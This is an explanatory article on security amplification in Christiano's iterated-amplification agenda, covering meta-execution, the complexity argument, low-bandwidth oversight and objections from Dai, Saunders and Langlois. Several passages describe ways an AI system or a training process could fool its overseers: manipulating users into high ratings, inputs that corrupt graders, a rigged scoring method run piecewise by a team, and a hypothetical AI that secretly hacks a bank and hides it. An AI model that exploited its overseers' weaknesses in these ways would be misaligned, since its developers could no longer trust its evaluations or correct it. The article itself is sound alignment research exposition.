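# Security amplification: making amplified overseers robust to adversarial inputs

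## The problem: a group of overseers that is harder to attack than one

Security amplification is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their operators intend. Training an AI system usually requires an overseer, a person or another system that judges or guides its behaviour. A misleading argument, a threat or a strange piece of text can make an otherwise sensible overseer respond badly. The problem is to combine many copies of one overseer into a group that is harder to corrupt in this way than any single copy. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed it on his blog in October 2016 as part of a larger scheme for supervising AI systems more capable than people.

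### Iterated amplification

The larger scheme, iterated amplification, starts from the problem that some work is too large for one person to do or judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Suppose an AI system has written a two-hundred-page report comparing the designs and recommending one, and an overseer has to grade it. She cannot check every cost estimate and traffic forecast herself.

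So she splits the job among copies of an AI assistant. One copy compares how useful the two designs would be, another compares their costs, others look for risks, and she combines the answers into a grade. This step is called amplification, which means making a stronger system by having many copies of an agent work together or one agent work for much longer. The team is slow and expensive, so engineers then train a fast model to reproduce what it does, a step called distillation. The new model replaces the assistants, the overseer leads a better team, and the cycle repeats. At first the assistants answer at random and she does everything alone. Once they have learned her simplest answers, she can build slightly harder ones from them.

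Distillation can take two forms, and both matter for security. The new model can learn to imitate the team or learn by reinforcement, with the team's approval as its reward.

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealized version of the team. It is a tree of people who answer questions by passing subquestions to copies of themselves, who do the same in turn. Alex Zhu, in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), describes it as an infinite tree of humans in boxes, but warns that only the team in the amplification step resembles this tree and that a distilled model may think quite differently. The tree's important feature for security is that every node is the same person, with the same blind spots.

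Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, lists three conditions for the scheme to work. Distillation must preserve alignment, amplification must preserve it too, and at least some people must be able to reach arbitrarily high ability by delegating repeatedly. Security amplification is part of what the amplification step would need to provide. Christiano and his co-authors tested their method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, and it learned them almost as well as a model trained on the correct answers. These early experiments have little bearing on security amplification, because a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human and there was no human weakness to exploit. In OpenAI's shorter account for general readers, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Christiano and Amodei described the idea as being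 in its very early stages.

The copies on the team have to preserve corrigibility. A corrigible agent is honest, helpful, and willing to let people find and fix its mistakes. Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* (2017) that corrigibility tends to repair itself. An agent with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants can still tell that she would like that idea to be more accurate, so it will help to improve it and will try to build successors that do the same. He compares such agents to walkers along the bottom of a ravine, who stay on course despite small missteps. On this view, a failure is a discrete event in which an agent stops being corrigible altogether, and it makes sense to ask how often that happens and what triggers it. Christiano concedes that corrigibility learned from data is itself open to failures of robustness and so cannot be the protection against them, which means something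 else has to deal with the inputs that cause an agent to stop being corrigible.

### Why inputs are dangerous

An attack here is an input that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively, whether someone designed it or it was found by chance in a search. People are vulnerable to many kinds of attack. They fall for tricks and give in to threats, and the software they use to read and answer may have bugs.

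This matters even if nobody intends harm. Suppose that one in every hundred thousand phrasings of the transit report's summary would win a top grade from the overseer regardless of the recommendation's merits. A human consultant who writes one honest report will almost certainly never hit on such a phrasing. A training process that tries a million phrasings and keeps the best-graded one will find about ten of them, and it will keep one because they score highest. Christiano and colleagues describe the same effect with customer ratings. Reported satisfaction is a fair sign that a service does people good, but a system that maximizes it may manipulate users into giving high ratings.

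During distillation, a model that imitates the overseer well enough will also imitate her reaction to the adversarial phrasing, and in the next round copies of that model make up her team. Christiano hoped to reverse this process by starting with a person, training a model that inherits her vulnerabilities, combining copies of the model to remove some of those vulnerabilities, training a new model on the result, and repeating. The agents would not need to become smarter. If it worked, even fairly weak agents could judge the results of a very extensive search without the search exploiting their vulnerabilities.

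### Why voting is not enough

The obvious way to make a group more dependable than its members is to let them vote. Take 11 independent agents, each of whom answers a question correctly 80% of the time. The chance that at least six are right is

P = Σ C(11, k) · 0.8ᵏ · 0.2¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6 to 11, which comes to about 98.8%.

Reliability amplification means combining agents that fail at random into a group that fails less often. Iterated amplification depends heavily on it, because splitting up a job creates more chances for error. If the verdict on the transit report rests on 100 judgements, and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is wrong.

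The calculation holds only if the graders' errors are independent. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* gives the example of a team made of copies of Christiano himself. If one copy feels an irresistible urge to cause destruction on one day in a million, a large enough team can outvote him. But if a clever argument persuades one copy to sabotage the project, it will persuade the others too. Likewise, if an argument in the report always fools one copy of the grader, it fools all 11, and the majority is wrong every time. A vote makes the group more likely to do whatever its members already tend to do on that input, so if the argument fools each copy only 80% of the time, voting raises the error rate to 98.8%.

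Exact copies are the extreme case, but agents that are only similar have the same problem. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) combined several reward models into an ensemble. The ensembles did better than single reward models, but the language models trained against them still learned to score well with bad answers, because all the members of an ensemble made similar errors.

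### The definition

Christiano's problem is to use an implementation of a policy A, along with any other available tools, to build a second policy A⁺ that is much more secure. A policy is a rule, usually a trained model or a person, that maps each input to a response. A runs in a second and A⁺ may take a day, so A⁺ can consult A tens of thousands of times, even if it makes one call after another. In the running example, A is a quick reaction to a question about the report, and A⁺ is the team's full day of work.

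A policy is secure to the extent that it is hard to find an input on which it behaves badly, which loosely means failing to do even roughly what people wanted. Christiano prefers this measure to the share of all possible inputs that are bad. That share can be tiny even when bad inputs are easy to find. For example, if a grader fails only on reports that open with one particular sentence, anyone who knows the sentence can break the grader at once. But if finding a bad input takes an exponentially large effort, nobody will encounter one in practice.

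An attack can be difficult because it needs computing time, many tries, or close knowledge of the overseer, and making it harder in one of these ways may not make it harder in the others. Christiano asks only that difficulty increase greatly by some reasonable measure, but he requires each round of amplification to multiply it, so that an attack on A⁺ takes, say, twice as long as an attack on A. If an attack on the original overseer takes one day of work, twenty rounds of doubling raise that to about a million days, while twenty rounds that each add a day raise it to 21.

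The starting policy A must already be fairly secure. Voting has a similar threshold: if each of the 11 graders is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, so the group does worse than a single grader. A⁺ consists of thousands of calls to A, so if ordinary, randomly chosen inputs make A fail with any significant probability, some of those calls will fail even without an attacker. Christiano thinks a careful person is secure enough to serve as the starting policy, because other people cannot reliably exploit one.

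The group also has to become safer without first finding out what its weaknesses are. Christiano does not count it as a solution if a clever team discovers the harmful phrasing and guards against it, because the method also has to protect weak agents and hold against attackers smarter than the team. His candidate, meta-execution, would show each copy only a small part of the input, and a later variant limits overseers to inputs from a set small enough to check. He expected one mechanism to amplify both capability and security, but he treated security separately because it might prove possible or impossible independently of the rest.

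Security amplification followed by distillation would remove only the vulnerabilities that came from the human. The learning process can introduce other flaws, and a model may be unable to represent or learn a secure policy. Christiano leaves these problems to other methods.

Christiano also excludes the protection of an overseer from the very agent she is training, because distillation already depends on it. Without distillation, the time required grows too quickly. A second round built directly on the first would replace each one-second call with a day's work, so a day of 86,400 calls would become 86,400 days, or about 237 years. But a team's judgement can be distilled into a new model only if the team can tell whether that model is behaving well. Christiano treats this as a separate problem, informed oversight. Zhu explains the proposed solution by comparing the overseer to a meticulous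 boss who questions an employee about a report and punishes any answer that does not hold up. The team would question the new model in this way at random, and the model would be weaker than the team. Zhu admits that nothing guarantees the model's answers will match its actual reasoning.

### Zhu's summary of 2018

Zhu wrote his FAQ in July 2018, after many conversations with Christiano, to clear up confusions about the research agenda. It describes security amplification in one line, as "winnowing down the set of queries" that cause the combined system to "go insane". It also describes reliability amplification, which combines agents that are right perhaps 80% of the time into a group that is right with arbitrarily high probability. Zhu presents both as Christiano's approaches to the worry that a team of well-meaning agents may not itself behave well.

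His wording is looser than the definition. Having fewer bad queries does not necessarily make them harder to find, which is what matters to an attacker.

The FAQ also lists what Christiano considers the agenda's main open problems. The first is worst-case guarantees about the reliability and security of the AI assistants. The others are extracting useful information from what goes on inside a model, formalizing corrigibility, and amplifying capability without introducing misalignment. Zhu answers "Not very close" to the question of how close the agenda was to completion, and adds that robustness to adversarial inputs was an unsolved problem in machine learning as a whole. Christiano had asked for corrections to serious errors in earlier drafts, and he endorsed the final version as a reasonable representation of his views, though he would have put many small points differently.

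### Three questions for any proposed solution

The stronger system must be built from the same policy, A. The definition allows other tools, but A has to do the judging. If the overseer of the transit report hands it to a different, tougher grader, she may well get a better grade, but she has not learned how to make a secure group out of insecure members. Once her own system is the strongest available, she will have no tougher grader to turn to.

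An argument written to fool one reader of the full report may fail against a team simply because the attacker didn't design it for a team. In a fair test, the attacker targets the whole system, studying how the team divides the report and combines its answers, and then searching for an input that corrupts the final grade.

Testing whether amplification multiplies the attacker's effort, and whether the gain survives distillation, requires comparing the effort needed to break A, A⁺, and the fast model trained on A⁺. A lower success rate for a fixed set of attacks doesn't answer either question, since a new attack may take no more effort than the old ones did. If A, A⁺ and the fast model take 1,000, 2,000 and 1,000 attempts to break, the team was twice as secure as its members, but distillation lost the gain, and the next round starts at the same level of security as the last.

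## Breaking inputs into harmless pieces, 2016 to 2018

Christiano's candidate solution is meta-execution. Each copy of the agent reads a few small pieces of the input and handles the rest through pointers, which are labels for material the copy has not opened. This is meant to keep any one copy from reading a whole argument, since some arguments might fool anyone who read them from start to finish.

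### How meta-execution works

The basic unit is a message, a short text that may contain pointers to other messages or to agents. For example, "Which is larger, [x] or [y]?" is a message, and [x] might stand for a single number or a whole budget. Because the messages it points to can contain further pointers, a tree of short texts can represent an object of any size.

Work begins with a message asking what an agent in state [red] should do after receiving input [blue]. A copy of the agent sees that text and nothing behind the pointers. It can then do any of the following:

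- open a pointer and read the message behind it
- create a new agent and receive a pointer to it
- send a message to an agent and read the reply
- finish by replying to whoever asked the question.

A copy can put pointers into the messages it writes, so it can pass on material it has never read. In the transit example, it could ask another copy "What does [report] say the tunnel will cost?" and receive the reply "The estimate is [c]", without opening either pointer.

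Messages and agents are immutable. A copy that asks for the list [purple] in sorted order gets a pointer to a new list, [black], and [purple] does not change. A copy that asks agent A a question gets an answer and a pointer to A′, a version of A that remembers the exchange, while the original A does not. Christiano chose this design because programs that change their own memory depend on conventions about what may change and when, and every copy would have to know those conventions from the start. With immutable messages, a copy only has to know what makes an answer accurate and helpful. The design also limits the damage from a corrupted copy, which cannot tamper with work others have already done and can mislead the copy above it only through its reply.

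The first copy receives a budget of, say, 10⁹ operations. Opening or sending a message uses one operation. The sender must also give the recipient part of its budget, and the recipient can return whatever it does not use. A copy with nothing left must reply immediately, but it can use the reply to ask for more operations and explain why it ran out.

The final answer is itself a tree of messages. The system turns it into ordinary text by asking a series of small questions, such as what the first character is, what its numerical code is, whether that number is zero, and whether it is even or odd. These eventually become yes-or-no questions, which the system can ask again if it gets any other reply.

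### Tracing a sentence

For example, suppose the input is "Ana is not playing solitaire." The first copy receives it as "the string with list of characters [s]" and does not open [s]. Other copies find the spaces by checking one character at a time and return "the sentence with list of words [v]". Here [v] stands for a list of five pointers, each to a copy that has seen one word and can answer questions about it.

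Another copy now asks what part each word plays. It learns that [a] names a person, that [d] is an activity, that [e] can be the object of that activity, and that one of the remaining words makes the sentence negative. From these replies the team builds a representation of the meaning:

| Pointer | What a copy sees on opening it |
|---|---|
| [m] | the assertion that [a] satisfies property [y] |
| [y] | does not satisfy property [z] |
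| [z] | is currently performing action [w] |
| [w] | activity [d] with object [e] |

The team can use this representation without reassembling the sentence. Suppose a copy has to answer "If [m] is true, is [a] performing action [w]?" It opens [m], [y] and [z], finds that the assertion denies that [a] is performing [w], and replies "no" without needing to open [w]. One copy has read "playing" and another has read "solitaire", but neither has seen the other's word.

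Some copies look at small, raw pieces of the input, and all the others read messages that other copies wrote. An attacker chooses the input, but the copies choose how to represent it, and they try not to write anything that one of them would handle badly. Christiano hoped that the attacker would have to do extra work to overcome their efforts.

### Three test cases

Christiano tried the idea on three imaginary weaknesses, looking for one that would remain about as easy to exploit after a round of amplification.

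The simplest is a magic phrase. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire", or even thinks of them. Splitting the input stops the attacker from showing the phrase to a copy directly, but the copies might still write it to one another. They cannot deliberately avoid it, because they do not know which phrase is harmful, but they can vary their wording at random. The attacker then has to devise an input that makes the copies produce one particular phrase with high probability, which is probably much harder than typing the phrase.

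The phrase may still turn up by accident. Suppose each message has a one-in-a-million chance of containing it, a job takes 10,000 messages, and one appearance ruins the job. About 1% of jobs then fail. These failures come from the copies' own random choices, so they are independent across runs, and taking a majority vote of three runs cuts the failure rate to about 0.03%.

Random wording offers little protection if the harmful phrase is a common one. An agent that fails on the words "one more" will rarely finish a job, and Christiano considers such an agent too insecure to start from. The defence also weakens if the attacker picks a subject that people can discuss in only a few natural ways. And if the idea itself is harmful, paraphrasing the sentence that expresses it doesn't help.

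Unreasonably compelling arguments, which persuade people whether or not their conclusions are true, exploit a weakness of that kind. Christiano trusts a good overseer to learn from other people's arguments, but a far more intelligent system might find arguments that could convince her of almost anything. Splitting the text into words does not solve this, because someone eventually has to judge whether the argument holds.

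His defence is to split up the judging too. A copy receives the question "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" and decides how to check an inference of that type, instead of reading all three and noticing whether the inference feels right. Other copies then carry out the checks. If the transit report's argument is that a tunnel will pay for itself because a similar one did, one copy might compare the passenger numbers of the two cities while another looks up who paid for the earlier tunnel, and neither has to read the report's most persuasive paragraph.

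Christiano considers an evaluation to have gone wrong if the overseer, after fully understanding how she was persuaded, would not think she should have been persuaded. She can therefore check whether an outline of her reasoning should have convinced her. If the outline looks sound but the conclusion is false, one of its steps may hide a smaller compelling argument, and another round of amplification can split that step further. The outline itself may also have misled her.

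An attacker could look for an argument that persuades the overseer and keeps persuading her when she reads an outline of how she evaluated it, an outline of how she evaluated that outline, and so on. Such an argument would limit how much security amplification could provide. If a search can find one within a million attempts, a successful attack will never need more than a million attempts, however many rounds of amplification come first.

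Christiano was unsure whether to call this a failure. An argument that survives so much scrutiny looks like one that the overseer accepts for reasons she endorses, and he found it very hard to imagine a plainly wrong argument surviving it. But she may endorse bad reasons if her judgement is poor. Someone who thinks that a run of losses makes a win more likely will accept an argument based on that belief and will also approve an outline of it. Splitting the argument might expose the mistake, because a copy asked only whether one coin toss affects the next may answer correctly. If she gets that question wrong too, every level of review will repeat her error. Christiano thought it much more likely that copies would be unable to evaluate arguments in this abstract way at all and would have to go back to reading them.

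Christiano's remaining case is an appeal to a broken intuition. A person may be able to answer a question in twenty seconds without being able to explain the answer. Most such answers may be sound, but Christiano gives the example of a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes someone panic and answer irrationally. An attacker could arrange a problem so that everything depends on an intuition like this. For instance, the transit report's whole recommendation might depend on whether it is worse for a thousand commuters to lose ten minutes each or for one commuter to lose a week.

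Here the team cannot split the judgement further, but it can be careful about how it uses the answer. It can ask many versions of the question with details changed at random, look for reasons this intuition might be unreliable, and compare the answer with answers to similar questions. It can also treat a strong reaction as one piece of evidence instead of as conclusive.

These precautions catch errors that depend on how a question is worded. They help much less if the intuition itself is wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal in any colour and at any angle. Measuring the lines reveals the error, but many moral and practical intuitions have no comparable check. Christiano replies that if an intuition passes every test the team can devise, it is unclear why it should be called a vulnerability, though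 he does not think this is necessarily reassuring.

Christiano described the discussion as vague and intuitive, and proposed testing the ideas with people in the role of the copies. One experiment would compare decisions that people reach through pointers with decisions they reach by reading everything. Another would test whether a person could make decisions without ever encountering a chosen simple idea, even when someone designed the inputs to bring it up. He had already tried meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer, which made him significantly more optimistic. But using a procedure doesn't show how well it resists attack, and he expected that even if meta-execution worked, it would be hard to tell whether it made anything more secure.

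### The complexity argument

In March 2018 Christiano offered a more general argument that does not depend on listing weaknesses one by one. Suppose every query has a measurable complexity, k, and a group can answer any complex query by splitting it into simpler ones, down to a set of basic queries of complexity k⁰ that cannot be split. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single agent. Christiano hoped that kᴬ is greater than k⁰. If so, any input complex enough to be an attack is also complex enough to split, and its pieces end up too simple to be attacks. The simplest attack on the group would then have to be more complex than the simplest attack on one agent, and an attack on a group made of groups would have to be more complex still.

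The argument needs five things:

- a procedure for splitting queries, for which Christiano uses meta-execution
- a suitable measure of complexity
- a reason to believe that every query above k⁰ splits into strictly simpler ones
- a reason to believe that every query below k⁰ is safe
- a reason to believe that a group behaves corrigibly if all its members do.

To measure complexity, Christiano imagines a person who picks queries at random by many different strategies, none of them malicious. Sometimes he types a random string, sometimes he asks about an event in his life, and sometimes he flips coins to work his way down a hierarchy of topics. Half the time he thinks of a random query and then picks one of the subqueries that would come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the chance that he ends up with the query Q, then the complexity of Q is

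k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A 40-bit query comes up about once in 2⁴⁰ draws, or roughly once in 1.1 trillion. Each extra bit doubles the number of draws, so a round of amplification that adds one bit to the simplest attack doubles the random search needed to find it. This fits the requirement that each round multiply the attacker's work. Having more attacks shortens the search. If 1,024 different attacks have 40 bits each, a random search finds one of them about once in 2³⁰ draws, or once in a billion.

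The next step is to show that splitting makes queries simpler. Take a subquery Q′ such as "When did [a] happen?" It can come up in answering "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" and also in answering "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" Call all the queries that lead to it Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and suppose that each query has N subqueries. Half the time, the person picks a query and then one of its subqueries. He picks the parent Qᵢ with probability µ(Qᵢ) and then chooses Q′ from its N subqueries with probability 1/N, so this route contributes µ(Qᵢ)/2N. Adding up the parents, and allowing for the other ways he might arrive at Q′, gives

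µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ)/2N.

For example, suppose N is 16 and Q′ has 64 equally likely parents of 40 bits each. The parents' total probability is 64 × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻³⁴. Dividing by 2N = 32 gives 2⁻³⁹, so Q′ has a complexity below 39 bits and is at least one bit simpler than its parents. With only 32 parents, the bound is 2⁻⁴⁰, which does not guarantee a reduction of any particular size. With a single parent, it is 2⁻⁴⁵, so Q′ could be more complex than its parent.

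A subquery therefore has to be one that many different queries could produce, so that its parent is hard to guess. With N = 16, it has to discard about five bits of information about its parent. Pointers help because "When did [a] happen?" could come from far more queries than the same question with the event spelled out.

An attacker will look for the exceptions, such as a small family of strange questions whose subquestions mostly belong to the same family, so that splitting them never produces ordinary questions. Christiano wrote that there was "no way" his definition of complexity was the right one. He suspected that a better version would need the links from subquestions to questions to form a small-set expander, a network in which every small group of nodes has many links leading out of it. That would rule out such families, and it might also rule out the argument that survives every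 level of review, if judging that argument raises only questions on which it works again.

Even when the bound holds, progress can be slow. At one bit per split, a 40-bit query needs 14 splits to get below 27 bits, and a full tree with 16 branches at every split would end in about 7 × 10¹⁶ subqueries. Distillation between rounds could make this computation feasible.

### Are the simplest queries safe?

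The argument also depends on the simplest queries containing no attacks. Christiano proposed to test this by brute force. One person generating a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce two million a year and take 50 years to reach 10⁸. But Christiano guessed that people who made some effort to look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. A search equivalent to 10⁸ random queries would then take the ten people about five years if they were 10 times as effective, and less than three weeks if they were 1,000 times as effective.

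He had in mind a careful overseer, such as a thoughtful AI researcher briefed on every known problem, and said he would be surprised if the search found an attack on her. If it did, he thought she could probably learn to resist it. He felt "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries (about 27 bits) to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with a number like 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), but he did not know where in between attacks would start to appear.

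If 10⁸ random draws turned up no attack, the testers could be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about three in every 10⁸ draws. That would be good evidence about the queries an overseer meets by chance, but it would not show that attacks are absent. The search would have about a 90% chance of missing a particular attack that comes up once in 10⁹ draws, and a 37% chance of missing one that comes up once in 10⁸. An attacker who knows about a missed attack can look for an input that the team will break down into that query. The testers also have to recognize attacks, which is easy if the overseer starts talking nonsense but hard if she only grades slightly too generously.

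### When every member behaves well

Even if every query is safe and every copy stays corrigible, the group as a whole may not be corrigible. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives an example in which the operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes more views as a subgoal, and another pursues it competently without knowing what it is for, for instance by counting every view three times. The team is then working against the operator's purpose, even though no one has attacked anybody.

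Christiano describes a similar accident within meta-execution. One copy asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions seem innocent, but the second sets the team to maximizing a description that may be wrong, with no reason to let the user correct it. In a later discussion he suggested asking what to do given that the description is only a best guess, which leaves room for checking with the user. He was not certain that a team could stay this cautious throughout a computation. The people involved would have to understand which kinds of optimization cause the trouble, and he was optimistic mainly because he expected researchers to make progress on that theory.

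He also worried about ideas and habits that spread through the group. A large group repeats some of them and drops others, and this selection could favour ones that pursue goals of their own. Christiano thought that applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups would probably deal with this, but said the tools for analysing the problem were missing.

In a note added later to his 2016 proposal, Christiano wrote that he still found the basic approach plausible but that it was now clear meta-execution on its own "can't work". He didn't explain why in the note. The reason may be that some human abilities disappear when people have to exercise them in small pieces, a difficulty he had acknowledged in 2018.

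## Low-bandwidth oversight and the objections to it, 2018 to 2022

People lose ability when they work in small pieces, and how much they lose depends on the size of the pieces. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, pointed out that Christiano's posts allow for two very different overseers. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each task, reads as much of the input as she can in that time, and may look at whatever her assistants send back. A low-bandwidth overseer may read an input or an assistant's reply only if it belongs to a set small enough to check for attacks, and she passes everything else along without reading it.

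Saunders had at first pictured high-bandwidth oversight. That version of the scheme is easier to understand, and engineers could already have tried it in some form. But one corrupted copy could spread an attack to the others, and a larger team gives an attacker more copies to corrupt. He concluded that Christiano's argument for security needs low-bandwidth oversight.

### How little a low-bandwidth overseer sees

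Christiano had guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and that a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. Saunders worked out roughly how much an overseer could read at each size:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
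| An image in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

His figures for typical English allow only about 2.6 bits per word, so real sentences would probably have to be shorter. The overseer of the transit report might be able to read "Is [a] larger than [b]?", but she could not read a full paragraph of the report at either limit.

Because the set of possible inputs is finite, a lookup table of the overseer's response to each one could in principle replace her. At 30 seconds a response, 500 people could fill in a table of 10⁸ entries in about a year. Nobody could write out 10³⁰ responses, but the argument doesn't require anyone to. If no number of copies of a lookup table could accomplish a task, no team of low-bandwidth overseers could either.

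People therefore have to solve some hard problems before they start. They need a way to split tasks into tiny pieces that preserves corrigibility without losing too much ability, and a definition of corrigibility precise enough to tell whether a given split preserves it. They also need an explicit procedure for philosophical questions, such as what makes one theory of decision-making better than another, because no copy will see enough of the question to use its own judgement. A high-bandwidth team could leave much of this to a competent person with a good summary.

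Saunders thought that in a low-bandwidth system, people first work out how to reason explicitly and the AI then learns the explicit version, so it doesn't really learn to reason from people. He warned against combining the intuitive appeal of high-bandwidth oversight with Christiano's confidence in the low-bandwidth kind, and said the distinction had made him more nervous about the whole approach. He still thought high-bandwidth oversight was worth studying, partly because if people can't split a task into large pieces, they won't be able to split it into small ones. Christiano also thought that methods for preventing worst-case failures in the final model might make it secure even if its overseer was not.

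### The translation example and universality

The best-known example of a skill lost under low-bandwidth oversight comes from Wei Dai, a cryptographer and frequent critic of the scheme. A translator has learned from many examples how French sentences correspond to English ones, but he can't explain how he translates, so he has to read the whole sentence. If each copy of him sees only a word or two, "il pleut des cordes", which means "it's pouring", may come out as "it rains ropes".

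*Universality and security amplification* proposed continuing to split tasks and accepting the loss. After enough rounds, the team may know no French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. Christiano called its members impoverished overseers, able to respond to perhaps the billion most common queries. Such a team could still produce good translations if it learned to use outside sources, including human translators, and the distilled model could retain what the team learned from them. But outside sources can mislead, so the team has to weigh each one's benefit against its risk. Christiano claimed only to have separated this danger from the problem of training the agent, not to have removed it.

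Some abilities might return in a different form. In a comment that Saunders quotes, Christiano describes three rounds of a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving, who was researching debate between AI systems. Two players argue about what an image shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, then supports this by saying that two lines meet at about 60 degrees, and so on until the players disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thought that the honest player could win quite easily, and that a team could therefore recognize images by following the same steps in reverse. Three informal rounds are weak evidence, and images suit the method unusually well because every dispute ends in a pixel that anyone can check. Examining small pieces of "il pleut des cordes" would not settle a dispute about its meaning, which depends on how French speakers use the whole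 phrase.

The loss of French would matter less if the team could still reason its way to whatever else it needed. An overseer is universal if enough copies of it, working together, could become arbitrarily good at reasoning, even if they lacked the knowledge for some particular problems. If impoverished overseers are universal, then a table of responses to simple questions, consulted enough times, can produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. Such a table must exist if people are universal, since it could cover every question a person could put into words in a lifetime. But nobody knows whether a table small enough to check would be enough. Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that amplification, if it worked well, would use a core of reasoning that people understood explicitly rather than a messy one learned from people.

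Christiano returned to the question in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), asking whether a question-answering system can be better informed than any particular simpler computation. He thought the alignment of iterated amplification largely depended on whether HCH has this property. A team without this property might have to judge a model that has information the team cannot obtain.

### Whether corrigibility survives splitting

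In March 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach would fail. He gave $5,000 to Dai, $3,000 to Eric Langlois for a comment on the announcement, and $2,000 to Saunders for explaining low-bandwidth oversight.

Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) applied the translation example to corrigibility. A helpful person relies on a sense of what others mean, what they value, and when to check with them, and he can't fully explain that sense, just as a translator can't fully explain his knowledge of French. If a city asks for the cheapest transit design, a person understands that the trains still have to run, but a copy that sees only fragments of the request may take it too literally without noticing that it had another meaning.

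Dai thought outside experts would not solve this. If the team shows an expert long questions, it may corrupt the expert and then learn from the corrupted answers. If it asks only short questions, it may never obtain the knowledge it lacks. If the system has to learn nearly everything from outside, it is unclear why amplification is better than applying machine learning directly.

Christiano called this "a reasonable but not decisive objection". Much of the disagreement arose because he and Dai understood the word "corrigible" differently. Dai gave the example of an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, unaware that its user would consider this wrong. Christiano saw this as a failure of competence, and would call the AI incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it expected the user to correct it. An agent may need much less understanding to avoid such concealment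 than to know everything a user would object to. Christiano hoped to begin with overseers who reliably avoid such concealment and to let their understanding of the user grow with amplification. Dai accepted that he had misunderstood the term and added a note to his post.

This answer leaves open whether the result would be useful. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Saunders suggested that overseers who see a lot might be competent but work against the user, while overseers who see very little might keep good intentions but lack competence. He didn't know whether anything in between would provide enough of both. One possibility was for researchers to spend a long time preparing an overseer for her small set of questions. Dai replied that the copies of the overseer would then be "human transistors", carrying out an algorithm that the researchers could program into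 a computer.

Christiano saw two advantages in low-bandwidth oversight over programming the algorithm directly. First, the algorithm might work but be far too slow, in which case amplification and distillation could produce a fast approximation. Second, a person limited to small inputs can still do more than hand-written rules. However, he agreed that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities. An attacker could exploit this with a request that means one thing to the person who approves it and another to the team that carries it out.

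### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Langlois argued that meta-execution is Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any computation. The copies could use one pointer to represent a computer's memory and another to represent its current position in that memory, and update both. Turing completeness is easy for a system to acquire, so he expected any team useful enough to answer general questions to have it. An attacker might then find an input that makes the team run a program the attacker chose, even though no copy sees anything that could corrupt it.

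He compared this to return-oriented programming, a software attack in which an attacker who cannot add his own code to a program strings together short pieces of the code already there. Something similar could happen with the transit report. Suppose it includes its own scoring method, with weights for forty criteria that the author chose to make the tunnel win. One copy looks up a weight, another multiplies, and a third adds up the results. Each copy does its work correctly, but together they run the author's program and score the tunnel highest.

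Saunders added that designers might have to accept this possibility and hope that harmful inputs are hard to find. Limiting what each copy sees could then make matters worse, because the team would be less likely to notice such an input. For example, someone who reads the whole scoring method may realize the author rigged it, but a copy that sees only one multiplication cannot tell.

Christiano described Langlois's argument as an intuition pump for why security amplification may be harder than it looks, which seems fair. A team that can run any program need not run every program it receives, just as a person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation, given enough time, but doesn't follow every set of instructions he reads. A careful copy would ask whether to use the report's scoring method at all before asking anyone to multiply. But then the team's security depends on asking the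 right questions about the input as a whole, and checking that every small input is safe doesn't show that the team will ask them.

### Training as a search for flaws

Dai later turned to the risk that training itself would lead a model to the overseer's weaknesses. This was prompted by a change of plan at Ought, a research organization that studied how to split difficult problems among people. Its experiments tested whether people could solve problems this way, not whether a team working this way could resist attack. In 2019 Ought moved from having people answer questions in pieces to having them evaluate answers in pieces. A model can learn from answers by imitating them, but evaluations would serve as a reward, so training would favour whatever the team overrates.

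An overseer who looks for hostile plans in the model's reasoning will find none, because it is the training process that searches for flaws in the team's judgement. The model's reasoning may be about something unrelated and still happen to trigger one of these flaws.

One of Christiano's answers was to keep the model close to an imitation of the team. For example, a quantilizer picks at random from the best few percent of the options an imitator would produce, instead of always taking the top one. Suppose one phrasing of the transit report in 100,000 wins an undeserved top grade. A quantilizer that picks from the best 1% will choose such a phrasing at most once in 1,000 times, as long as the imitator produces them no more often than chance would. That is far better than a plain search, but a job with thousands of choices would probably still include one. The quantilizer also gives up the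 best honest answers, so it is at a disadvantage against systems that search without restraint.

Christiano considered such methods tricky but possibly helpful. He thought researchers would have to fix the overseer's flaws in any case, because searching through many options for the highest-scoring one is too useful to give up after training, and amplification involves optimization of its own. He mostly hoped security amplification would fix those flaws. Dai replied that a search run by the team is probably safer than one run by the training process, because the team can adapt it to the situation and decide, for instance, how many options to try. He had also assumed low-bandwidth oversight from the start. He worried that people would make mistakes in splitting tasks, as they do in other kinds of programming, and that a search could exploit these mistakes even if no message could corrupt a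 single copy.

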